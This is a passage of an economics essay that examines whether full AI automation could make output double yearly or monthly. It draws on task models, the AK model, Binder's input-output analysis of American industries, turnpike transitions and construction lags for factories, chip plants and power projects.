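Other economists get much higher estimates from similar methods. Jones and Tonetti cite Aghion and Bunel, who questioned Acemoglu's choice of data and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year.

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and it overstates the effect of large ones when tasks are poor substitutes for each other. If machines became ten times as productive at half of all tasks, the theorem with fixed shares would give 3.2 times the output, while the task model would give 1.8 times at an elasticity of 0.5. Acemoglu's result is small because its inputs, 4.6% and 14.4%, are small, and neither describes an economy in which machines can do most tasks.

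### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu use essentially the same formula as Jones and Tonetti but emphasise how high the limit on output is. A hundredfold rise in output over ten years averages 58% growth a year. Even over seventeen years, it would exceed the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. They think only an elasticity below about a third would block massive increases, and they consider that implausibly low because the estimates they rely on for capital and labour are higher.

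Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 is just below that line, with good reason. When firms substitute capital for labour, they do so partly by handing whole tasks over to machines. Estimates of capital-labour substitution include this, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. This weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's argument but does not defeat it. At 0.3, with 10% of tasks left to people and all resources free to move between tasks, output could still rise 27-fold, which is 39% a year over a decade. Poor substitution between tasks keeps growth slow only while automation is gradual or people still do a large share of tasks.

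Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the hundredfold figure assumes unlimited machine input on the automated tasks. If AI added only nine times the present input, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They also see no obvious reason why the share of tasks left to people should be below 25%. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of their paper, accepts that a 25% share combined with strong bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. They consider the case for explosive growth from partial automation weaker than the case based on AI that can replace labour generally.

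That stronger argument assumes full replacement, in which doubling the machines also doubles the workforce. Some of the extra output also pays for research, which raises productivity further. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates even if doubling all the physical inputs multiplies output by only about 1.6, because research makes up the difference. They say that standard models predict explosive growth when AI replaces labour in most or all tasks. The algebra supports this much better for all tasks than for most, because if only people can do an essential task, their labour is still an input that investment cannot expand.

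In a simpler version without new inventions, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves 20% of output and an AI system equal to one worker costs less than about $15,000. That was close to their 2023 estimate of the computing cost alone, without a robot body, so the assumptions behind 30% growth are at least arguable. By the same formula, doubling every month would require an AI worker to cost roughly $100, which is a far more extreme assumption.

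According to Trammell and Korinek, growth takes off when capital becomes a "gross substitute" for labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them rises above one and a shortage of workers no longer limits what additional machines can produce. The elasticity is not above one today. Automating research alone would probably not be enough for growth to take off. Using a 2020 estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if production still needed people, automating research would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They add that faster research could still bring forward the automation of everything else.

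### Where the two sides part

The argument depends on whether people remain essential to some part of production, and for how long. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes when the last task that needs people is automated, while in Erdil and Besiroglu's it can stall if a quarter of tasks still need them. The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how much the remaining tasks limit growth, so it no longer matters once every task is automated.

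Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people may still do for several decades, such as calming a dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that by about 2030 robots will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth needs. The post attributes nearly all of the disagreement to when general-purpose robots will arrive, which Jones's slower forecast puts in the 2040s or later.

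That is probably too simple an account of economists in general. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Two experts can expect equally capable machines and still disagree about whether customers or the law would keep people in certain jobs.

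There are two reasons to doubt that human tasks would last indefinitely, though neither lets us predict when they would end. First, Baumol's disease makes these tasks ever more expensive, and Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages will eventually make it profitable to build any machine that can do the work, however costly the first ones are. Second, people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that matched all of them could also do the new kinds of work that keep appearing.

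### Weeks are a much harder test than years

A one-time rise in output can sustain moderate growth for a long time and very fast growth only briefly.

| Total rise in output | Lasts at 10% a year | Lasts at 30% a year | Lasts if output doubles monthly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 7 years | 2.6 years | 1 month |
| 10 times | 24 years | 9 years | 3.3 months |
| 100 times | 48 years | 18 years | 6.6 months |

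If machines could do tasks worth 90% of costs, growth of 10% or even 30% a year could continue for many years before the other 10% stopped it. By then, machines might well have learned to do much of the rest. Monthly doubling would reach the same limit in months.

For growth to continue, automation would have to remove the remaining human tasks as fast as output approached the ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, growth of 10% a year requires machines to take over about 4.8% of the remaining human tasks each year, only a little faster than Jones and Tonetti's figure for the computer industry. Growth of 30% requires about 13%. For output to double every month, the human share of tasks would have to halve every two months at an elasticity of 0.5, or about every six weeks at 0.3. At the historical rate of automation in American business, halving takes about 40 years.

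A short burst of fast growth is harder to rule out. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the task model, machines are scarce at first, and each new one frees a worker for a task that machines cannot do. If machines can do 90% of tasks, output grows in proportion to machines and workers combined until it reaches ten times what the workers could produce alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, the next four doublings of the machine stock raise output by 82%, 69%, 53% and 36%. Output could therefore double quickly several times without full automation, if workers can switch jobs immediately and the number of machines doubles every month.

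Physical output could keep doubling for longer than GDP, because the two may depend on different human tasks. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without any human labour, while consumer goods and services still need people. The machine stock can then grow exponentially even if consumption barely rises. The need for human kindergarten teachers limits the output of education, but not of steel. Steel and machinery output can keep doubling if machines do every task in the chain from mines and power stations to factories and building sites. The speed of doubling then depends on how quickly that equipment can reproduce itself.

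## How fast could today's industrial equipment reproduce itself without workers?

If machines needed no workers and their owners reinvested everything, today's production methods would probably let physical output double every seven to fifteen months. Some factories can turn out equipment worth as much as their own within weeks, but no factory makes everything it needs, and the economy as a whole takes far longer to copy itself.

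### The AK model

When machines do all the work, output depends only on how much capital there is. Economists call the simplest version of this the AK model, because output equals a constant, A, times the capital stock, K. Trammell's robots that build more robots are an example. A now means output per unit of capital, so its inverse is the capital-output ratio, or the number of years of output that the capital stock is worth. The growth rate follows directly:

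growth rate = saving rate ÷ capital-output ratio − depreciation rate

Suppose an economy's capital stock is worth two years of output and a tenth of that stock wears out each year. If the economy reinvests all its output, it grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in 21 months. If it reinvests half, the rate falls to 0.15 and doubling takes more than four and a half years. To double every month, even while reinvesting everything, it would need a capital-output ratio of about 0.12, which means its factories, mines, roads and power stations would together have to produce their own value in 43 days.

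The American economy is nowhere near that. *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts about $34 trillion of equipment, structures and public infrastructure. American GDP was a little under $20 trillion in 2017, the year the paper's production tables cover, so the capital-output ratio is about 1.7. With all output reinvested and roughly 6% of the stock wearing out each year, the AK model gives a growth rate of about 0.5 per year and a doubling time of 16 months. This estimate is crude because services such as haircuts and legal advice can't be turned into machine tools, but it is a useful check on more elaborate calculations.

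### What single factories suggest

Robin Hanson estimates a much shorter doubling time by starting from factories. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he writes that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. Today's growth comes mainly from innovation because more capital is of little use without more workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If machines could substitute for almost all factory workers, Hanson argues, the AK model makes it plausible that the economy would double every month or so.

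He gives no worked example for the range, but at least one factory came close to it. In January 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million plant where robots built other robots, with nobody present for one or two of the three daily shifts. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the original plan was to make about $70 million of robots and other electronic equipment in the first year, with a staff of 100. At that pace, the value of the plant's output would match the plant's cost in 28 weeks.

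But the $70 million is the full value of the products, including any metal, motors and electronics bought from other companies. If those made up half the value, the plant itself would add only $35 million a year and would take 13 months to match its cost. Its suppliers would also have to expand before it could use a second plant.

In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar partly avoid this problem by using value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the inputs it buys. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both figures as billions), so they would take about two years to produce the value of their capital. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the doubling time, but if new capital immediately started producing more capital, doubling would take only 69% as long, or 17 months.

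They then adjust the two years for factors the ratio leaves out. The estimate rises because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour makes up very roughly half of production costs. But automated factories could run day and night, and AI control might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate is roughly a year or less. The AI factor accounts for much of the reduction. It is based on the gains they expect from better workers and better-run firms, and they probably count some of those gains twice.

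Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. They put its cost at about $100,000. Working day and night, and twice as productively as the average manual worker, it would do $240,000 of work a year at American wages and earn back its cost in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because manufacturers spread that cost over many years. If they spread it over ten years, a one-year doubling time would make this part of the price ten times as large. New factories also take one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require building them in weeks. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human office and design work shortens it to about a year.

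The note puts less weight on the robot method, which seems right because that method values a robot's work at human wages, and those might fall a long way once robots were plentiful. The note is also not quite consistent about its conclusion, which is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the last doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years.

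Neither method accounts for what each industry needs from the others. Robot factories need steel, steel mills need ore and electricity, and all of them need buildings. Estimating how fast they can all grow together requires a model with many industries.

### Many industries at once

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output table in the 1930s to record what every industry buys from every other. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow. Putting the two together takes three matrices, which are grids of numbers with a row for each product and a column for each industry:

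- R, for recipes, holds the inputs that production uses up, such as the steel in each dollar of cars.
- W, for wear, holds what each industry needs every year to replace worn-out capital.
- C, for capital, holds the equipment and buildings that an industry must own to make a dollar of output a year.

If x is a list of every industry's output, production uses up Rx, replacement takes Wx, and expanding every industry at the rate g takes gCx. When nobody consumes anything and there is no foreign trade, these three uses account for everything the economy makes:

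x = Rx + Wx + gCx

This equation describes balanced growth, in which every industry grows at the same rate. If steel output grew more slowly than machinery output, machine makers would eventually run out of steel. If it grew faster, unused steel would pile up. The fastest growth that can continue indefinitely is therefore balanced, and the problem is to find the mix of industries that allows the highest g.

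Mathematicians call g an eigenvalue and the mix x its eigenvector. If each industry depends on all the others, directly or through its suppliers, only one mix has positive output in every industry. The g for that mix is the von Neumann growth rate. With a single industry, the equation reduces to the AK model with everything reinvested.

The tables are in dollars, but the answer does not depend on prices. If the price of steel doubled, each ton would count for twice as much both as an output and as an input, so the change would cancel out.

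The mix of industries matters, because an economy built for growth looks very different from today's. In Binder's solution, construction rises from 4.7% of American output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Shifting to this mix would take several years, but the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that a separate, fully automated sector would approach the same growth rate however little investment it started with.

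### What the American tables give

Binder applies this method to 398 American industries. The recipes come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose 2017 tables are the latest with this much detail. The bureau also estimates each industry's stock of equipment and structures, in roughly 60 categories from trucks to warehouses. Binder adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private industry could not operate without them.

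A given stock of capital produces more the longer it runs, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares four levels of use. The rates here come from its May 2026 revision, which recalibrated robot and computing costs and moderately lowered the results.

| How plants run | Labour is free | Paying for robots and computing | Robots and computing cost ten times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As they do now | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
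| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Day and night, as in an emergency | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

(Continuous growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets. All output goes into growth, and new capital starts work immediately.)

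Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the bottom two rows, because robots could shorten stoppages but not eliminate them. Even the most extreme case, with free labour and no stoppages, is six times too slow for monthly doubling.

The table also assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of how heavily they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, the highest rate would fall from 1.38 to about 1.29, while the emergency rate would fall by only 0.025. Actual wear probably falls between these two assumptions, because pipelines corrode even when idle, while cutting machines wear out mainly from use.

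Building the robots barely slows growth in the central case because they are cheap compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, about as much as a car, and replaces four full-time workers by running around the clock. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks.

Every replaced worker also needs computing. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would plausibly match a human brain. On that basis, one server with eight AI chips could do the work of about 130 people, who put in far fewer hours than a server does. Its full cost is about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, so it would pay for itself in 17 days if each worker cost $70,000 a year. (Binder gives about a week, but these are the figures that go into the model.)

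Even with robots that pay for themselves in six weeks, the economy would take longer than six weeks to double, because each robot also needs machines to operate and a building to work in. In the fastest-growing mix, construction and machinery together make up 37% of output, while robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the emergency rate in the revised table falls by about two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time lengthens from 11 months to 18. Binder, by contrast, says in an August 2026 article that even a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth. Costs could be higher still, since Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude. Such high costs might not last, though, because the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling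 quickly.

The results do not depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries and assuming that plants run as they do now. Without the two outliers, Ireland and Britain, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which means doubling in 15 months. Ireland's rate is 1.14 because multinational companies book profits there without having the matching factories, and Britain's 0.92 seems to come from a problem in its capital data.

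This agreement is only partly reassuring. The countries use similar technology, often from the same equipment makers, so they are not really independent tests. China is also missing, and Binder could not find detailed enough tables for developing countries, which may use less capital and therefore be able to grow faster.

### Factories without offices or canteens

These calculations assume that factories are copied as they are now, including everything in them that exists for people. For example, they count a mining company's staff lunches as an input to ore, and its trucks still have cabs for drivers. In *Going faster*, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder goes through every row of the tables and removes such things. Removing offices makes the biggest difference. Binder also applies a uniform 10% cut to equipment and structures that machines would still need but that include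 features for human operators.

This raises the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to about 1.15 per year before allowing for construction time, so output doubles in just over seven months. It is hard to dispute that the rate would rise, since a factory without workers doesn't need a payroll department, but some of the amounts are guesses. Firms buy legal, accounting and consulting services partly to manage staff and partly to make decisions that an automated firm would still have to make, and Binder calls the split a crude estimate.

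Binder considers three further changes, all less certain. One is that AI managers might bring average plants closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap.

Firms could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so making a machine last that long is mostly a waste. How much cheaper the equipment could be is very unclear. The upper estimates for each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude, and Binder acknowledges that no empirical figures support them.

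The last change is to use more labour and less equipment. Robots would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, so it would be worthwhile to have ten robots share simpler tools instead of giving one robot an elaborate machine. With building times included, removing what only people need gives a rate of 0.88, and all three changes together raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41.

Some historical evidence suggests that production methods that use less capital can work. Binder ran the calculation on American tables going back to 1947 and found that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since then. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital behind each ton of steel, so their equipment became slower at reproducing itself.

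Binder then had a computer pick the cheapest recipe for each of 97 comparable products from those used in five years between 1947 and 2017. The rate with building times is 1.12 when the calculation again leaves out what only people need and includes only the products easiest to compare across the years, which Binder matches by physical quantities such as tons and kilowatt-hours. It reaches 1.69 to 1.84 with all 97 products and the gains from better management and shorter-lived equipment. These higher figures are much less reliable because many of the comparisons behind them use price indexes to estimate how much 1987 machinery equals a given amount of 2017 machinery.

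Binder's central range for the growth rate with known production methods is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months. Monthly doubling would need a rate more than four times the top of that range.

### Why quick factories add up to a slower economy

Hanson's figure of weeks to months looks much more reasonable for a single industry. An industry's payback time is how long its capital must run to produce the amount of the industry's own output needed to build that capital again. This includes output used indirectly, such as the steel in the machines a steel mill buys. The American tables give the following payback times at emergency use, after removing what only people need.

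| Industry | Payback time | Highest growth rate this industry would allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 |
| Electric power | 30 days | 12.3 |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19.1 |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 |
| All industries together | 10 months | 1.15 |

Each industry in the table could double every month, a growth rate of 8.3 per year, if the other industries supplied all the inputs it needed. When the industries must all grow together and supply one another, the rate falls to 1.15 per year.

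The 18-day figure for iron and steel covers only the steel in a new mill, which also needs cranes, motors, buildings and a power supply. The industries that make those also have to supply every other growing industry, and they need steel to expand.

A made-up economy with two industries, steel and machines, shows how much this matters. Adding capacity for one unit of steel a year takes 0.08 units of steel and 0.5 units of machines. Adding capacity for one unit of machines a year takes 0.08 units of machines and 0.5 units of steel. Each industry has a payback time of 0.08 years, or 29 days. If it needed nothing from the other, it could grow at 1 ÷ 0.08, or 12.5 a year, and double every 20 days.

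But steelmakers have to supply both industries. When the two are the same size and both grow at the rate g, 0.08g of each unit of steel output goes to new steel mills and 0.5g to new machine factories. The total, 0.58g, cannot exceed 1, so g is at most 1.7 per year and doubling takes nearly five months. If each industry needed none of its own product, the limit would rise only to 2. Halving what they need from each other instead would raise it to 3.

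In a real economy, many small needs spread across industries can slow growth. If there were 51 industries instead of two, each with the same 29-day payback time and needing 0.01 units from every other industry, the total would again be 0.58 and the economy would grow at 1.7, though no single industry would look like a bottleneck. The American tables show a similar pattern. Making all energy free would remove the industries with the longest payback times but raise the overall rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

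Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on applying a factory's doubling time to the whole economy. The AK model has only one kind of capital, so its capital-output ratio has to cover everything from the mine to the finished machine.

A machine shop is a useful comparison because it can make much of its own equipment. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman argues that an automated shop could copy itself from steel and a supply of electronics. In a comment on Binder's work, he estimates that a shop with human staff would take about a year to double, before any gains from running it around the clock or making the equipment lighter. The tables list a payback time of 19 days for machine shops. The difference is partly due to working hours, and partly because Feynman's shop has to make nearly all the parts for a new shop, while an ordinary shop supplies only some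 of them.

### How much could the assumptions change the answer?

Full automation matters most. Binder estimates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. That would allow about four years of growth if production doubled every year, but only about four months if it doubled every month.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo (2026) comments on a Forethought podcast with Binder. Grilo accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks we can learn very little from them about how likely it is.

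Holding production methods at their 2017 level probably makes the estimate too low. An economy with vast amounts of AI labour would presumably find better ways to make things, and producing at a larger scale tends to cut costs. Some costs would rise, though, as miners turned to poorer ores and power companies replaced fossil fuels.

Another problem is that the tables describe average existing plants, while growth requires new ones. Binder uses the value of capital after depreciation. If a 15-year-old press has lost most of its value but still stamps as many parts as a new one, the tables understate the cost of building stamping capacity. If new capacity costs 1.5 times as much as the tables imply, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.53, and the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 16. New plants also tend to be more productive than old ones, which would offset some of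 this, but Binder's work does not establish how much.

The capital data are also much coarser than the recipes. They cover only about 70 groups of industries, so every industry in a group is assigned the same amount of capital per dollar of output. This could understate the needs of an industry that uses unusually large amounts of capital.

Averaging across industries can make growth look slower as well as faster. For the United States, the estimated growth rate rises from 0.54 with 45 industries to 0.61 with 398. But even the estimate with 398 industries assumes that everything within a category is interchangeable, as if a factory that needed advanced AI chips could use the simple ones in a washing machine.

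Advanced chips are the most worrying example, because every robot needs computing and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. Commenting as djbinder in reply to a reader, Binder doubted that chips would hold up growth, since they are a small share of the capital required and the industry could expand to make up for long lead times. Binder also acknowledged not having investigated this in detail, and said a larger sector could hide a chip bottleneck.

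Only a severe hidden bottleneck could by itself cap growth at the yearly pace. To hold the economy's growth rate below 0.79, some essential product would need a payback time of more than 15 months, compared with 41 days for oil and gas. Any essential product with a payback time above 44 days would rule out monthly doubling. Advanced chips also spend about 90 days in production, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In that time, an economy that doubled every month would grow eightfold.

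## How long would the first doubling take from today's economy?

After full automation, physical output would probably take four to five years to double the first time, and about half as long to double again. Growth rates like those above apply to an economy that already consists mostly of the industries needed for growth. Today's economy mainly serves consumers, and it produces too little machinery and metal, and does too little construction, to grow that fast right away. New factories and power stations also take months or years to build, and the faster an economy grows, the more these delays slow it.

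### Too few machines to make more machines

Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, machinery's share of output would be about 16 times what it is now. A restaurant can't make machine tools, so the economy has to reach that share by using its few machine factories to build more. Machinery output has to double four times to grow 16-fold, even if no other industry grows.

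In a simplified version of the problem, investors set up a fully automated sector next to the existing economy. The sector starts with nothing, receives a fixed amount of goods from outside each year, and reinvests everything it makes. If I is the yearly contribution and g is the rate at which the sector's capital can reproduce itself, its capital after t years is:

K = (I ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The sector's growth comes mainly from the contribution at first and later from its own output. Binder estimates that total output would double after about five years if the contribution were 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now invests in buildings and equipment. With 0.1% of GDP, it would take about twelve years. Cutting the contribution by a factor of 130 adds about seven years because the sector can make up the difference with about seven more doublings.

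By the same formula, even an automated sector that could double every month would take several months to match the old economy.

### The turnpike theorem

Suppose a country wants as much electricity as possible in ten years. It would end up with more power stations if it first built factories for the machines and metal that go into them than if it started building power stations immediately. According to the turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958, the best long-term plan is nearly the same whatever the country finally wants. It should move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay close to that mix for most of the period, and switch to the desired product only near the end. The name compares this mix to a turnpike, a toll motorway that drivers on a long journey will go out of their way to use.

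Binder models this change for 71 American industries. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of every industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to build. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. Its output must also cover what other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and household consumption at today's level. A computer then finds the quickest route to the fastest-growing mix. Real investors would coordinate less well than a planner who knows everything, so the results are closer to an upper limit on speed than to a forecast.

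| Conditions | Energy output doubles | Reaches 4 times | Reaches 8 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free, plants run as now | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Paying for robots and computing, plants run as now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Paying for robots and computing, plants run day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

(Time since full automation. New capital starts work immediately.)

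Energy grows slowly because power stations need a lot of capital and because energy is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less room to divert resources into it. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix, so growth is close to its maximum rate.

In a market economy, prices rather than a planner would shift resources into investment. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

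These results are for the United States, which imports much of its machinery. The world would probably start closer to the fastest-growing mix, because China alone makes more than half of the world's steel. That might shorten the first doubling of world output, but it would not raise the growth rate afterwards.

### Could the economy reuse what it already has?

The United States has roughly $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. In another version of the model, the planner can demolish any of these and use the components to build something else, with some loss. Energy output then doubles a few months sooner at most, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of the components.

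Most existing capital makes things people need, so scrapping it would lower living standards. The capital a fast-growing economy could most easily do without is mostly housing, shops and offices, which contain little that a steel mill could use. Letting households postpone buying durable goods, such as cars, also makes almost no difference to how long the first doubling takes.

Converting a working factory is more promising, because the building and some of the tools may already suit the new product. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that an American car plant could switch to a new product in six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

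### What a delay costs

All the times so far assume new capital starts work immediately. A factory that takes a year to build uses steel and concrete long before it produces anything. In a growing economy, builders also have to start more factories than the economy needs today, because it will be larger by the time they finish.

If the economy grows at a continuous rate g and new capital takes τ years to come into use, the economy will be e^(gτ) times larger by then. The lag therefore makes the share of current output that new capital takes up e^(gτ) times larger. A lag of one doubling time doubles the effective cost of capital, and a lag of six doubling times multiplies it by 64.

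| Lag | Cost of capital if output doubles yearly | Cost of capital if output doubles monthly | Payback time needed for monthly doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 44 days |
| 1 month | 1.06 | 2 | 22 days |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 8 | 5.5 days |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 64 | 16 hours |
| 1 year | 2 | 4,096 | 15 minutes |

(Costs are multiples of the cost without a lag. The last column ignores wear and assumes that all output goes into growth.)

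A lag also slows growth, which in turn makes the lag less costly, so the economy settles at a lower rate instead of stopping. If capital has a payback time of p years and nothing wears out, the growth rate satisfies:

g × p × e^(gτ) = 1

With a payback time of one year and no lag, the growth rate g is 1.0 per year. A half-year lag lowers g to 0.70 (because 0.70 × e^0.35 is about 1) and raises the doubling time from eight months to twelve. A one-year lag lowers g to 0.57, and a two-year lag lowers it to 0.43.

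The same construction lag slows growth far more when capital could otherwise reproduce itself quickly. With a payback time of 18 days (the figure for steel in the American tables), output could double every 12 days without the lag. A half-year lag would lengthen that to about ten weeks.

The lag is shorter than the building time because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. If they use them evenly over six months, the average wait is three months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the lag as half the building time, which works well for yearly doubling. For monthly doubling, this understates the cost, because the materials that wait longest add disproportionately to it. A three-month lag multiplies the cost by 8, but spreading the materials evenly over six months multiplies it by 15.

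The input-output tables already include some of the cost of waiting, but at ordinary interest rates. At 5% a year, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of capital. If the economy grew at 0.8 a year, the same lag would multiply the cost by nearly five. Binder corrects for this difference and assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

| How plants run | Growth rate without lags | Growth rate with lags | Doubling time with lags |
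| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As they do now | 0.51 | 0.45 | 18 months |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.64 | 0.55 | 15 months |
| Day and night, as in an emergency | 0.70 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.20 | 0.95 | 9 months |

(Continuous rates per year, with all output reinvested. All the figures include the cost of robots and computing, poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels.)

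Lags have a larger effect on the first doubling. In the transition model, when plants run day and night, an average lag of half a year adds about 1.7 years to the time energy output takes to double. This is probably because the economy has to build in several rounds and wait again in each one. It needs machine factories before it can make the equipment for power stations.

| Share of output reinvested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
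| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as possible | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| At most 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| At most 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

(Time until energy output first doubles, with plants running day and night.)

If the economy reinvests half its output and the average lag is half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

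The model leaves out two things that could change how long the first doubling takes. The first automated factories might take longer to build than later ones because builders would still be learning how, which would lengthen the doubling. The economy may also have moved some way towards the fastest-growing mix before full automation arrives, which would shorten it. The chip industry is already moving that way. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, spent $40.9 billion on new capacity in 2025, and in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) it raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion.

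### How long do factories take to build?

Binder estimates that a large plant takes about six months to build with best current practice, based partly on Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which supposedly took 168 days. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) traces that number to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which counted 168 working days from permits to the connection of electricity. At five working days a week, that is nearly eight months.

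The plant was also not yet selling cars when it got its power. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 3Q* (2019) gives a building time of ten months and describes the plant as "ready for production". Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) reports that the car plant took about a year from groundbreaking to official operation, while Tesla's newer battery plant nearby took nine months. Production then has to build up. Tesla's original factory in California spent months trying to reach 1,000 Model 3 cars a week.

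These are unusually fast projects. Denain and Rivière find that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months in China, or 6 to 9 if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

Robots could work through the night, and AI could coordinate deliveries and crews. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that this might cut construction time to three to six months. That seems plausible for a simple factory whose equipment is already available, and it would be fast enough for yearly doubling. But if every factory took three months to build and builders used materials at a steady rate, monthly doubling would require capital throughout the economy to have a payback time of about 13 days. With known production methods and no construction lag, the payback time is about ten months.

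Chip plants take much longer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach mass production, Focus Taiwan reported. For its next generation of chips, TSMC puts the whole process, including developing the technology, at five to seven years. Wei expected TSMC's 2026 spending on new capacity to add little to output that year and only marginally to output in 2027, according to TrendForce. Meanwhile, TSMC is getting more from its existing plants, for example by converting tools from an older generation of chips to a newer one.

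If chipmaking capital took an average of two years to come into use, yearly doubling would make it four times as expensive. The economy could probably afford this if chip plants remained a small part of its capital, which supports djbinder's argument that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. Under monthly doubling, the same delay would make the capital nearly 17 million times as expensive. No industry is small enough for the economy to afford that, so chipmakers would have to build and start up new plants in weeks.

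Power projects can take even longer, and only part of that time is spent on physical work. The third reactor at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia entered commercial service in 2023, ten years after builders poured its first concrete. SunZia, a 550-mile transmission line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years in planning and permitting before construction began in 2023. Using robots to string the cables faster would not settle a dispute over the route.

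AI data centres are among the fastest large projects to build. In 2024 the AI company xAI got its Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days by filling an existing factory building with chips that other companies had already made. An economy that doubled every month would soon run out of empty buildings, and it would need new chip plants as well as new data centres.

### How quickly could factories produce enough robots?

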